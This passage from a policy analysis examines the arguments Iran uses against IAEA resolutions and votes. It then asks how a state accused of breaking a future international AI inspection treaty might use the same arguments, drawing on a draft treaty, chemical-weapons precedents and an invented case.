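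India's main reason for voting against Iran was probably its own nuclear agreement with the United States. President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced the plan in July 2005, but Congress had to change American law before it could take effect. Members of Congress warned India that its position on Iran would affect their votes. In January 2006 the American ambassador in New Delhi, David Mulford, said publicly that the deal would die in Congress if India did not vote against Iran. In 2007 Stephen Rademaker, who had been an assistant secretary of state when India voted, called India's votes "coerced".

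India also had its own reasons. Singh told parliament in February 2006 that another nuclear-armed state in the region would not be in India's interest. His government also wanted to know more about Khan's smuggling network because it was based in Pakistan. India kept voting for resolutions on Iran in 2009, 2011 and 2012, after the Nuclear Suppliers Group had granted it an exemption. American pressure therefore doesn't fully explain the earlier votes, although India still wanted good relations with Washington. India has abstained in every vote since 2020 for which its position is on record.

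### What an abstention means

Iran treats abstentions as a sign that its critics are weak. After the June 2026 vote, its mission in Vienna called the result "shaky", and in September it stressed that the Board had not adopted the text by consensus, Murphy reported. In June, 21 of the Board's 35 members (60%) voted for the resolution. The Board's rules count only votes for and against, and by that measure 21 of 24 (88%) supported it.

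Countries that abstained did not necessarily side with Iran. Governments seldom explain their Board votes in public, but the IAEA's record of the 2015 General Conference includes several governments' reasons for abstaining on a resolution about Israel. Brazil said it did not disagree about the larger issues and firmly supported universal membership of the NPT. Thailand also agreed with the substance and said it had abstained to help keep a positive atmosphere. India objected that the text covered matters outside the Agency's remit, the same reason it had given in 2009.

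Brazil and Thailand agreed with the aim of that resolution but doubted that passing it would help. A government could similarly want inspectors back in Iran but fear that a resolution would give Iran a pretext to keep them out. That fear had some basis, because Iran expanded its enrichment after the resolutions of November 2022 and November 2024 and cancelled the Cairo understanding after the one in November 2025.

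Even if every abstainer had voted against, all 14 resolutions would have passed. The closest results would have been 19 to 15, in November 2024 and November 2025. To defeat those two resolutions, Iran would have needed every abstainer and at least two of the governments that supported them to vote against them.

Abstentions still matter when a government changes its position. South Africa supported a resolution in 2022 but abstained on one in 2025, so the sponsors lost a vote even though Iran did not gain one.

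### Why support rose in 2026

The rise during 2026 is easier to interpret than earlier changes because it did not come from changes in the Board's membership. The same 35 members sat in November 2025, June 2026 and September 2026, since newly elected members take their seats after the General Conference, which opened the week after the September vote. The resolutions gained two votes by June and two more by September, while abstentions fell from 12 to 10 and then to eight, so at least four governments changed their position.

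Diplomats named the opponents to reporters but not the governments that switched, so their reasons are uncertain. Iran's own military actions may be one reason. On the day of the June vote, the United States launched air strikes on Iran, and Iran fired back at countries in the region, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Jordan and Saudi Arabia had seats on the Board. Many governments that disapproved of the bombing also had reason to disapprove of Iran's response.

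Iran's treatment of inspectors had changed as well. In November 2025 it could point to recent visits at undamaged sites, and in June Najafi complained that the resolution ignored this cooperation. By September it had admitted no inspectors in the latest quarter. Governments that had abstained to give diplomacy more time now had much less progress to point to. This lack of progress would matter to members in any region, such as Ghana or Thailand, whereas anger at Iran's attacks would mainly affect the Arab members. Knowing which states switched would therefore help show which reason mattered more.

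Governments could also vote for the September resolution to show concern about the missing uranium without expecting to cause new sanctions. The 2006 report to the Security Council led to several rounds of sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), but Russia and China were now likely to veto new ones. For that reason, Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, called the resolution an "exercise in futility", according to Gauquelin and Zappei's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). But the June resolution did not report Iran to the Council, and it had already gained two votes.

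The sponsors may also have pressed harder for votes. Before the November 2024 vote, their delegations "engaged broadly with Board members" to explain the draft and hear objections, according to a joint speech reproduced in The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program* (2024), but this is ordinary diplomacy. Iran applied pressure too, warning two days before the September 2026 vote that it would retaliate if the resolution passed. No public evidence comparable to Mulford's warning to India shows that the United States forced any of the 2026 changes.

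Iran did no better at the Security Council. On 26 September 2025 the Council voted on a Russian and Chinese draft resolution that would have delayed the return of UN sanctions by six months. Four members voted for it, nine voted against and two abstained. Of the Council's six non-aligned members, Algeria and Pakistan voted for the delay, Guyana abstained, and Panama, Sierra Leone and Somalia voted against.

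Iran later complained that Western governments were blocking the "balanced proposal" from China and Russia, according to The New Region, an Iraqi news site. But the proposal got only four votes, so it would have failed even if no country had a veto. The split among the non-aligned members also undercuts Araghchi's later claim that the Non-Aligned Movement had firmly rejected snapback.

### Votes on Israel at the General Conference

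For years, Arab states, with Iran's support, asked the General Conference to pass a resolution on "Israeli nuclear capabilities", which called on Israel to join the NPT and put all its nuclear sites under safeguards. The votes on it are the best available measure of how many governments will act on the complaint behind Iran's non-party claim.

The Arab states have won once, on 18 September 2009, when the resolution passed by 49 votes to 45 with 16 abstentions, according to the IAEA's record. Canada had tried to stop the debate but lost that vote by 53 to 45. Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Nigeria, Peru and Uruguay voted to let the debate continue but abstained on the resolution. They apparently thought the Arab states deserved a vote but did not want to criticise Israel by name.

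The Conference rejected a similar resolution by 51 votes to 46 in 2010. Nurja and Crail's *IAEA Vote to Press Israel Falls Short* describes extensive American lobbying against it. The United States argued that the resolution could harm Israeli-Palestinian peace talks and the planned conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. American officials also asked the sponsors to withdraw the text and not raise the subject for a year, but the sponsors refused.

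The Arab states held back in 2011 and 2012, hoping that Israel would attend the conference if it did not feel singled out. When the conference did not take place, they tried again and lost by 51 to 43, according to Davenport's *IAEA Members Reject Israel Resolution*. More than 60 members abstained or were absent. The Arab states lost by 58 to 45 in 2014, according to Davenport's *Resolution on Israel Fails at IAEA*. In 2015 they lost by 61 to 43, with 33 abstentions.

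The records for 2009 and 2015 name every voter, so they show which states changed their votes. All 45 states that opposed the resolution in 2009 opposed it again in 2015, and 16 more joined them. Ten of the 16 belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement, including Kenya, Rwanda, Panama and Fiji. Another 11 states, including Ethiopia, Ghana, Singapore and Thailand, voted for the resolution in 2009 but abstained in 2015.

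In 2015 an Iranian diplomat read out the Non-Aligned Movement's statement on Israel, which objected to a "selective approach" to nuclear capabilities in the Middle East. The resolution then put to a vote contained a demand that the leaders of the whole Movement had made at their summit three years earlier. Of the 75 members of the Movement that took part in the vote, only 39 supported the resolution, while 26 abstained and 10 opposed it.

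#### The same principle without Israel's name

Egypt's yearly resolution on safeguards in the Middle East makes much the same demand, but of every state in the region. The General Conference adopted it in 2015 by 126 votes to none, with 14 abstentions, on the same afternoon that it rejected the Arab resolution. Egypt's resolution still received 120 votes in September 2025, according to *IAEA General Conference adopts Egypt’s resolution on nuclear safeguards in Middle East* (2025) in Ahram Online, which belongs to an Egyptian state-owned newspaper group.

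In 2015, 52 states voted for Egypt's resolution and against the Arab one. They accepted that every state in the Middle East should join the NPT and open its facilities. Israel was the only state there that had not joined, but the 52 rejected a separate resolution about it.

The United States abstained even on the general version, both on Egypt's resolution as a whole and on its paragraph asking all states in the region to join the treaty. Israel cast the only vote against that paragraph. Egypt's delegate found it worrying that the United States, one of the three governments that hold the treaty's ratifications, would not vote for a call to join it. The American delegate said his government supported much of the content but not the wording.

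European governments can be accused of inconsistency. In 2009 Sweden, speaking for the European Union, argued that singling out one country did not improve the atmosphere at the Conference. Britain, France and Germany had already helped to bring resolutions about Iran to the Board, and two months later they brought another. They could answer that Iran had broken an agreement it had signed, while Israel had not, an argument Israel made during the debate. That legal difference is real, but Sweden gave a different reason, and an objection to singling out one country ought to apply to Iran as well.

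#### Did support for the Israel resolution help Iran?

Eleven members of the Board that voted on Iran in November 2009 had supported the resolution on Israel in September. If those governments thought Israel's position excused Iran, they should have opposed the November resolution, which criticised Iran over its hidden enrichment plant at Fordow.

Of these eleven governments, only Cuba, Malaysia and Venezuela sided with Iran. Burkina Faso, China, Mongolia and Russia voted for the resolution against Iran, Egypt, Pakistan and South Africa abstained, and Azerbaijan was absent. More of them therefore supported demands on both Israel and Iran than defended Iran. Eleven is a small number, and Russia and China have since changed sides on Iran, but the result fits the Movement's written position, which calls for inspections in Israel and does not exempt Iran from them.

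### Iran's proposed ban on attacks

Governments have also found it easier to condemn attacks on nuclear sites in general than to condemn those who attacked Iran. In September 2009 the General Conference took up the subject at Iran's request and adopted a decision without a vote. The decision recalled the earlier resolutions against armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities and accused no government.

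Iran asked for much more in September 2025. With China, Russia and a few other states, it proposed a resolution that condemned the June strikes on its facilities and said states must not attack or threaten peaceful nuclear sites. The United States lobbied hard against it. Diplomats told the Associated Press that American officials had raised the possibility of cutting the Agency's funding if the Conference adopted the text and moved to restrict Israel's rights as a member.

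Eslami publicly accused the United States that week of making threats and putting political pressure on other countries, according to Israel National News. Iran withdrew the draft before a vote. Najafi said several governments had asked Iran to wait, and that it would raise the matter again at the 2026 conference.

Ynetnews' *Iran pulls resolution banning strikes on nuclear sites after US push* quotes the American representative, Howard Solomon, as saying that the draft "would have been overwhelmingly defeated". He was probably right about the outcome, since resolutions naming Israel had lost by growing margins and this one also blamed the United States. But a government sure of an overwhelming victory would have had little need to mention the Agency's budget. The Americans may have feared a closer result, or worried more about Israel's membership than about the draft.

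The withdrawal is poor evidence of what members think about attacks on nuclear sites, because they never voted and the United States, the Agency's largest contributor, had given them a reason to avoid the question. The reported pressure supports Iran's complaint that the United States can keep criticism of itself out of the Agency's official record.

Iran has continued to press the issue. *Iran strongly blasts US lawbreaking at IAEA*, from the Iranian news site Tabnak, describes Najafi speaking to the General Conference under an agenda item that Iran had proposed on attacks. He thanked the countries, including members of the Non-Aligned Movement, that had condemned the American and Israeli strikes. Eslami was still demanding a condemnation in late November, so the 2026 conference had not settled the matter to Iran's satisfaction.

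### Elections to committees

Iran has done better in elections for posts at international meetings. In September 2025 it became one of eight vice-presidents of the General Conference with the backing of its regional group, the Middle East and South Asia, according to *Iran elected as vice-chair of IAEA General Conference in Vienna* (2025), by Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna. The conference president read out Iran's name with the others, and the American delegate objected.

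The United States had more support when it objected to Iran receiving a leadership role at the 2026 NPT review conference. Fox News' *Outrage at UN* reports that Australia and the United Arab Emirates supported the American objection, and that Britain, France and Germany expressed concern. The Emirates belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, so even a conference role for Iran had become controversial within the group.

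On 15 September 2026, six days after the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, the dispute led to a General Conference vote on Iran's bid for a seat on the General Committee, which reviews the agenda, the programme of meetings and delegates' credentials. Najafi said Iran won with 44 votes, according to HispanTV's *Otro revés para Washington* (2026), and a spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation called the result a heavy defeat for the United States.

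The vote was a defeat for the United States, which had tried to keep Iran off the committee. But only 44 of the Agency's roughly 180 members, less than a quarter, voted for Iran. Those 44 may have been defending the custom that regional groups choose their own candidates, since a government that lets the United States block Iran's seat could lose its own in the same way.

The same custom probably explains why Iran received many more votes in November 2026, when the UN General Assembly elected it to a committee that oversees the organisation's priorities. The Jerusalem Post's *UNGA elects Iran to committee overseeing organization's global priorities* reports 144 votes. The UN's Economic and Social Council had nominated Iran in April, and members usually approve such nominations whatever they think of the candidate's conduct.

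## How a state accused of breaking an AI agreement could argue the same way

No state can yet use these arguments to keep out AI inspectors, because no binding international agreement provides for any. The idea of an "IAEA for AI" dates from at least May 2023, when OpenAI's leaders proposed an international authority that could inspect the most powerful AI projects and require audits. By early December 2026, governments had issued declarations and held talks but had not agreed to let foreign inspectors into data centres.

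The most important talks are between the United States and China, the main frontier states (states that host the developers of the most capable AI models). Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that they held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. That month, Trump and President Xi Jinping also agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

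Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on a further understanding that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how this understanding would work.

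Other governments want more, and in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc (2026), *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). On 23 November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua (2026), *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to "evaluate and verify risks" (Xinhua (2026), *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*).

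The Paris Call of 9 November comes closest to outside inspection. It commits developers to support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories, while Stanciuc counts six countries and ten companies (*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). The United States and China did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussions.

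### A draft treaty with inspectors

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty with inspections in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction unless governments halt its development. They admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, but their draft is detailed enough to test Iran's four claims against.

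It limits the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, inspectors from the United States and China would have to approve the work in writing at the site. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

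An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. It could order a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, and the inspected state would have 24 hours to grant access. Both that state and the state that requested the inspection would have to approve the inspectors. No state would face more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changed the limit.

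### A frontier state outside the agreement

A state accused of breaking an AI agreement could make the non-party claim by asking why it should open its data centres while a frontier state remains outside the agreement. This could easily happen. A treaty among the governments that signed the Paris Call would begin without the two countries where developers train most of the leading models.

As with Iran, the legal answer would be that a state that has joined a treaty must keep it whatever non-members do. But the state would have a more substantial complaint than Iran's. Inspections in Iran are useful to its neighbours even though Israel has the bomb. If the danger is a superhuman AI that nobody can control, a model trained in one non-member could threaten every member, and inspecting the members would not prevent it. Scher and colleagues compare a single superintelligence built outside the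 agreement to a mass thermonuclear exchange. Members would also give up military and commercial advantages that the non-member kept.

Their draft is designed to discourage states from staying out. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-members. A member could also take "protective actions", including sabotage and military strikes, against a non-member that tried to build superintelligence. Israel built its nuclear arsenal outside the NPT and kept American support, but a state outside this agreement would struggle to get the chips.

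That only works if both frontier states join. The American company Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, so if the United States stayed out, it could cut off the members' chip supply without risking its own. The accused state's complaint would then be strongest, and the draft would contain no good answer to it.

### Unequal inspections

A small state could also complain that inspectors visit its data centres while frontier states rely on voluntary testing. It could find plenty of support in American documents. In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations told Senate leaders that the companies' commitments to transparency were "ultimately only voluntary" (ARI, 2026). The Brussels Times'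 *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that in the same month AI executives signed an agreement with Trump that focused mainly on self-regulation.

The American system is not entirely voluntary. The legal publication Lawfare reports that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. But in that case a government was controlling a company on its own territory. A small state could reply that it also supervises its own companies, and ask why only its supervision needs foreigners to check it.

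Scher and colleagues remove part of this complaint by applying the same training limits to every member, including the United States and China. The NPT never did that for nuclear weapons. But inequality remains in three other places.

One is the treatment of models that already exist. According to the draft, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Their owners could keep using them, but nobody could train a new one of that size without a special exemption. This resembles the NPT's 1967 cut-off date, since countries that were early would keep something that latecomers could not make. The effect would be milder, because developers have published many of these models for anyone to use.

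An accused state could also point to the Executive Council. All of the Council's members must agree to a challenge inspection, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own sites. No country on the IAEA's Board has such a veto. The Council's members could also amend the treaty without anyone else's consent.

The last concerns military and intelligence data centres, where the draft allows foreign inspectors less physical access. The big military powers have the most of these centres. Scher and colleagues concede that different rules for different sites might damage the agreement if governments see the rules as unfair.

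Developing countries have so far asked mainly for access to AI. At the Barbados summit where Guterres spoke, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. Their position resembles the Non-Aligned Movement's defence of peaceful nuclear technology. The draft would normally let members buy chips from one another in return for accepting inspections. But chip-making equipment would require approval from both the United States and China, so other countries would have trouble building their own chip industry.

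### Secrets in the data centre

A state could probably make the sovereignty claim more easily about a data centre than about an enrichment plant. A large data centre may hold hospital records, bank data and military files alongside the AI work inspectors want to check. A trained AI model is also easy to steal. A spy who left with the design of Brazil's centrifuges would still have had to build the machines, but someone who copies a trained model has the finished product.

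The draft protects some information. Inspectors could not take storage devices or data out of the building, and the treaty's technical staff would see training data only under supervision. But a state would have to give the technical body a copy of its trained model on request. Under the draft, members will not gain access to models they did not train, yet the technical body must pass everything it receives about compliance, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Those two rules are hard to reconcile, and an accused state could reasonably ask which one applies to its model.

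A state could also argue, as Iran does, that it owes only the access it agreed to. This argument would be harder to settle for AI because the rules would need frequent changes. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could change the training limits immediately for 30 days in an urgent case, and the council could then make the change permanent. A project that was legal when it began could become a violation before it finished. The state accepted this procedure when it joined, which is a good legal answer, but it would not do much to satisfy a government that had no vote on the new limit.

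### An accuser that attacks or cuts off supplies

Iran worries that inspectors' findings will help its enemies choose what to bomb. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would give its members grounds for a similar worry. Within 120 days, each member would have to register the location, type and number of its AI chips, with serial numbers where available, and then update the register at least every 90 days. The United States and China would receive all of this information. Scher and colleagues write that gathering chips in declared places would also make it easier for other members to disable the chips if a state persisted in breaking the agreement.

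They cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the June 2025 strikes on Iran as precedents for protective actions. Members would agree in advance not to treat such actions as provocations if they were proportionate. A member that had accepted those terms would find it hard to argue that a strike within them breached the treaty, but it would still have a strong reason to keep its chips off the register.

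States that had never joined, or had left, would not have agreed to anything like this. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter and says that self-defence may have to be pre-emptive. Israel made a similar argument for its 1981 attack on Iraq's reactor but did not persuade the Security Council.

Export controls would give some states a milder version of the attack claim. A US rule came into force on the day of the Shenzhen summit. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Refusing to sell chips is not an attack, and the United States has no general duty to sell them. But a state that had obtained chips despite American controls would expose its suppliers and customers if it declared the chips, even if it had never broken the AI agreement. It might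 refuse inspectors to hide smuggling rather than a forbidden model, and outsiders could not tell which.

### An invented case

In this imaginary case, Arvenia, a medium-sized country, has joined an AI agreement with the training limits and inspection powers described above. Only one of the two frontier states has joined. Arvenia has declared a data centre with computing power equal to 10,000 H100 chips, and says the centre only runs existing models.

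In March, satellite images and electricity records show the centre working at full power for six days. That alone proves little, because running a popular model can also use a lot of power, but an engineer who has left the country says the centre was training a new model. If 16 chips need about 730 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, 10,000 chips could do it in about 28 hours (10,000 ÷ 16 = 625, and 730 ÷ 625 = 1.17 days). In six days they could perform about five times as many operations as the limit allows. The agreement's council orders a challenge inspection, and Arvenia refuses. The left-hand column gives its foreign ministry's statement, sentence by sentence.

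| Arvenia's statement | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "We accepted limits on training, but we never agreed to show foreigners our defence ministry's files." | Sound | Inspectors don't need those files. This justifies keeping them away from part of the system, but not from the training records. |
| "The world's most powerful models are being trained in a country that has not signed and that nobody inspects." | Sound as a complaint | It is true and important, but Arvenia knew it when it joined. |
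| "Last year a member of this agreement sabotaged the cooling system in this very building, and that member will read the inspectors' report." | Sound, if true | Arvenia can fairly object to that member's inspectors and ask for limits on who sees the details. |
| "Nobody has shown that we trained a prohibited model." | Answerable | The best evidence is in the records that Arvenia is withholding. |
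| "The centre belongs to a private company, whose contracts forbid it to disclose its customers' work." | Answerable | Arvenia promised to control companies on its territory, and a private contract cannot cancel a treaty. |
| "Our own safety institute has examined the centre and found no violation." | Answerable | The institute may be right, but it works for the accused government. Arvenia could release the records it examined. |
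| "We will discuss access when the council has condemned the sabotage and our chip suppliers have resumed deliveries." | Buys time | Neither step would change what happened in March or make a visit safer. |
| "Meanwhile, the operator is replacing the centre's storage systems as part of planned maintenance." | Buys time | The replacement could destroy the evidence before anyone sees it. |

The three sound sentences support limiting an inspection, but not refusing it. Arvenia could respect all three and still give inspectors a sealed copy of the centre's records. The order of the sentences makes the statement persuasive, because a reader who has just agreed that the sabotage was outrageous may be more willing to accept the demand for a condemnation.

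The sentence about maintenance is the most revealing, though it sounds the most harmless. An innocent government, even an offended one, would want to preserve records that could clear it. Still, operators do replace equipment, and an outsider could not be sure that this replacement was meant to hide something.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Governments own or closely license nearly all nuclear plants, but private companies train most leading AI models. South Korea's claim that it had not known about its scientists' uranium experiments was hard to check. A similar claim would be much more plausible from a government if companies in its country rented computing power to thousands of customers. A data centre might be in one country, its owner in a second and the customer in a third, and each government could tell inspectors to ask one of the others. The agreement proposed by Scher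 and colleagues would make each member responsible for everyone under its jurisdiction. This would give inspectors a government to hold to account, but would not ensure that the government knew what had happened.

Private companies also give inspectors more potential witnesses to a secret project, because their staff change jobs, move abroad and talk to colleagues elsewhere. The draft offers asylum to those who report violations. Iran's nuclear scientists had far fewer opportunities to speak out.

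A count of operations is also a less reliable measure than an amount of uranium. The uranium needed for a bomb stays much the same, but the operations needed to reach a given AI ability fall by a factor of three each year, according to an estimate the draft cites. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 10²³ in two years (10²⁴ ÷ 3² = 1.1 × 10²³). In a little over four years it would take fewer than 10²², and nobody would have to report it. A later paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), puts the yearly improvement at about sixfold, in which case this would take about two and a half years.

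Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they say nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore propose limiting computing power and banning research that would make training more efficient. Because the limit is on computing power rather than abilities, an accused state could admit to crossing it but argue that its model is weaker than older ones that other countries still use, and it might be right. Iran can't make an equivalent argument about uranium enriched to 60%, which is dangerous whoever made it.

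Evidence of nuclear work is also unusually hard to remove. Inspectors found uranium particles at Varamin 16 years after Iran demolished most of the buildings. A trained model is a computer file, and one with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive small enough for a pocket. The draft would let officials watch the suspected site during the 24 hours before an inspection and search people and vehicles leaving it. But someone inside could send the file over the internet and erase the training records in far less time.

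Delay would therefore do more damage than Iran's seven-month refusal did at Varamin. In seven months, Arvenia's data centre could carry out about 180 training runs at the limit, and inspectors might find no trace of them. Electricity records, purchase records and witnesses would remain, but these would rarely prove what the chips had been used for. As with Iran's uranium, the inspectors might only be able to say that they could not verify compliance.

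Finally, the accused may be a frontier state. Iran complains of discrimination partly because it lacks the power to stop resolutions against it. Under the draft, the United States or China could veto the inspection, so neither would need to complain. Scher and colleagues expect the two to watch each other with their own intelligence agencies, but other members would have to trust what those two chose to tell them.

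Russia, a nuclear power, has already used something like the attack claim. In its history of arms control, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats the US-Russian nuclear treaties as perhaps the closest precedent for an AI agreement. Russia suspended the last of them, New START, in February 2023 and alleged that the United States had not complied. President Vladimir Putin said that the West had helped Ukraine attack Russia's strategic bomber bases and now wanted to inspect Russian defence sites. The United States could not force Russia to readmit its inspectors, and responded by withholding some of its own data.

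## Treaty terms that would weaken a discrimination claim, and their costs

A government accused of breaking an AI agreement can complain of discrimination whatever the agreement contains, but the terms affect whether other governments believe the complaint. At the IAEA Board, Egypt, India and South Africa have moved between supporting resolutions on Iran and abstaining, and better terms might persuade governments like these.

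### Equal duties for every member

A claim of selective treatment is easiest to make under a treaty with two classes of member, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has only one. Every member must declare and destroy any chemical weapons it has. The United States and Russia, which had the largest stockpiles, destroyed theirs under inspection. Members must also declare industrial plants that handle certain chemicals, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit these plants to check the declarations. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* calls these visits "cooperative events".

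Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory. The accused state can protect secrets by limiting what inspectors see, which is called managed access, but it cannot refuse the inspection. It must let the team into the site within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours of receiving the request.

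No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) called the idea "uncharted territory", two years after a gas attack killed 43 people at Douma. The Arms Control Association (2021) urged members to set a precedent. Members had investigated Syria through specially created missions instead, probably in part because a government that requests a challenge inspection risks a retaliatory request against its own sites, and embarrassment if inspectors find nothing.

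If members of an AI agreement left this power unused for decades, the first state it was used against could claim discrimination. They could avoid this by inspecting a few sites chosen by lottery each year, including some in the frontier states, so that an inspection would not imply an accusation.

Duties that are equal on paper may also be unequal in practice. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse a chemical weapons inspection that may threaten national security, although the Chemical Weapons Convention contains no such exception. Equal duties don't prevent complaints either. In 2021 the convention's members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights, and Syria and Russia called the process political.

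NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* gives the body's budget as €80.5 million, which is modest. The political difficulty would be much greater for AI, because the United States and China would have to open their military data centres on the same terms as everyone else. They might agree only if the rules were weaker for all.

### Waiting for the frontier states

The simplest way to prevent a non-party claim is to have the agreement bind nobody until every frontier state has joined. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a similar rule, under which 44 named states must ratify it before it takes effect. The United States and China never have, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and the treaty is still not in force. Iran and Israel have both signed without ratifying, so each can cite the other's failure to ratify to defend its own.

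The same rule would let either the United States or China prevent an AI agreement from taking effect. A list of named countries would also go out of date if a third country began to host leading developers. Defining a frontier state by its share of the world's AI computing power would solve that problem, but either country could still block the agreement.

The Chemical Weapons Convention needed only 65 ratifications, from any states, to take effect, but it restricted trade in certain chemicals with non-members. American chemical companies lobbied for ratification partly to avoid those restrictions, and the United States ratified four days before the convention took effect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, suggests applying similar pressure for AI by using export controls and energy policy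 to keep chips in cooperative states. Like the draft by Scher and colleagues, this would put little pressure on the United States.

As a compromise, the agreement could take effect without one frontier state but let members suspend their duties if that state had not joined after, say, three years. An accused state with a sincere complaint would then have a lawful way to act on it. But the agreement could collapse on a date known in advance.

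### A deadline for disputed sites

A state has a weaker sovereignty claim if it has already accepted a procedure that leads to access by a fixed date. The Additional Protocol has no deadline for settling disputes about access, so the JCPOA's negotiators added one for suspected sites that Iran had not declared. The deal's text, in the UN Security Council's *UNSC Res 2231* (2016), sets out these steps:

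| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The Agency tells Iran the basis for its concerns and asks for an explanation | No limit |
| If unconvinced, the Agency requests access and gives its reasons in writing. Iran may propose another way to settle the matter | 14 days from the request |
| If they still disagree, a Joint Commission of the deal's parties advises what Iran must do, by consensus or by five votes out of eight | 7 days |
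| Iran does it | 3 days |

The timed steps add up to 24 days. The Commission's members were the seven governments in the deal and the European Union. Wisconsin Project's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?* points out that Iran, China and Russia could not block a decision without a Western vote. The procedure was due to last 15 years. It offered Iran some protection, because requests had to respect Iran's sovereign rights and could not aim to interfere with its military activities.

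The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal Limits Inspectors’ Access to Suspicious Sites* argued that the real delay was 54 days, because a further 30-day dispute stage had to pass before Iran faced any consequences. The Algemeiner's *Iran Could Stall IAEA Inspectors More Than 78 Days Under Nuclear Deal* counted more of the later stages and noted that the opening exchange had no time limit. The Bipartisan Policy Center also objected that the only penalty was the return of all UN sanctions, which would end the deal. Inspectors with a weak lead would hesitate to risk ending the deal over what might turn out to be a harmless site.

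Acton (2015), in *Iran Ain't Gonna Sneak Out Under This Deal*, replied that 24 days would make no real difference. Inspectors had found nuclear traces at an Iranian workshop and a bombed Syrian reactor after both governments tried to remove them, and he thought a perfect clean-up would take many months. But Olli Heinonen, a former head of the Agency's safeguards department, said Iran could scrub a small building in 24 days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Former Nuclear Inspector*. Acton's argument also depends on nuclear material being present at the site, and some weapons research uses none.

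Nobody appears to have used the procedure. In the 2020 dispute over Varamin, the Agency asked for access under the Additional Protocol instead. The Commission might not have helped, because after the United States left the deal, the remaining Western members had four votes and would have needed Russia or China for a fifth. A deadline that depends on a vote can fail if the voters disagree, so it would be safer to copy the Chemical Weapons Convention and let the inspection go ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it.

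Twenty-four days would be far too long for AI, because an operator can erase training records in minutes. Members could instead require a suspected state to seal a copy of its records within hours, though the argument over who could open the copy might then take weeks.

Short deadlines would cause more false alarms, and a cheat could learn from fixed triggers how much it could do unnoticed. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence in stages, starting with requests for clarification, then focused investigations, then temporary pauses and partial penalties. Inspectors would then not have to choose between ignoring a weak lead and ending the agreement.

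### Inspection by a rival

Brazil and Argentina accepted inspectors while rejecting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which they considered discriminatory. Both had secretly developed enrichment plants. In July 1991, while still outside the NPT, they created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

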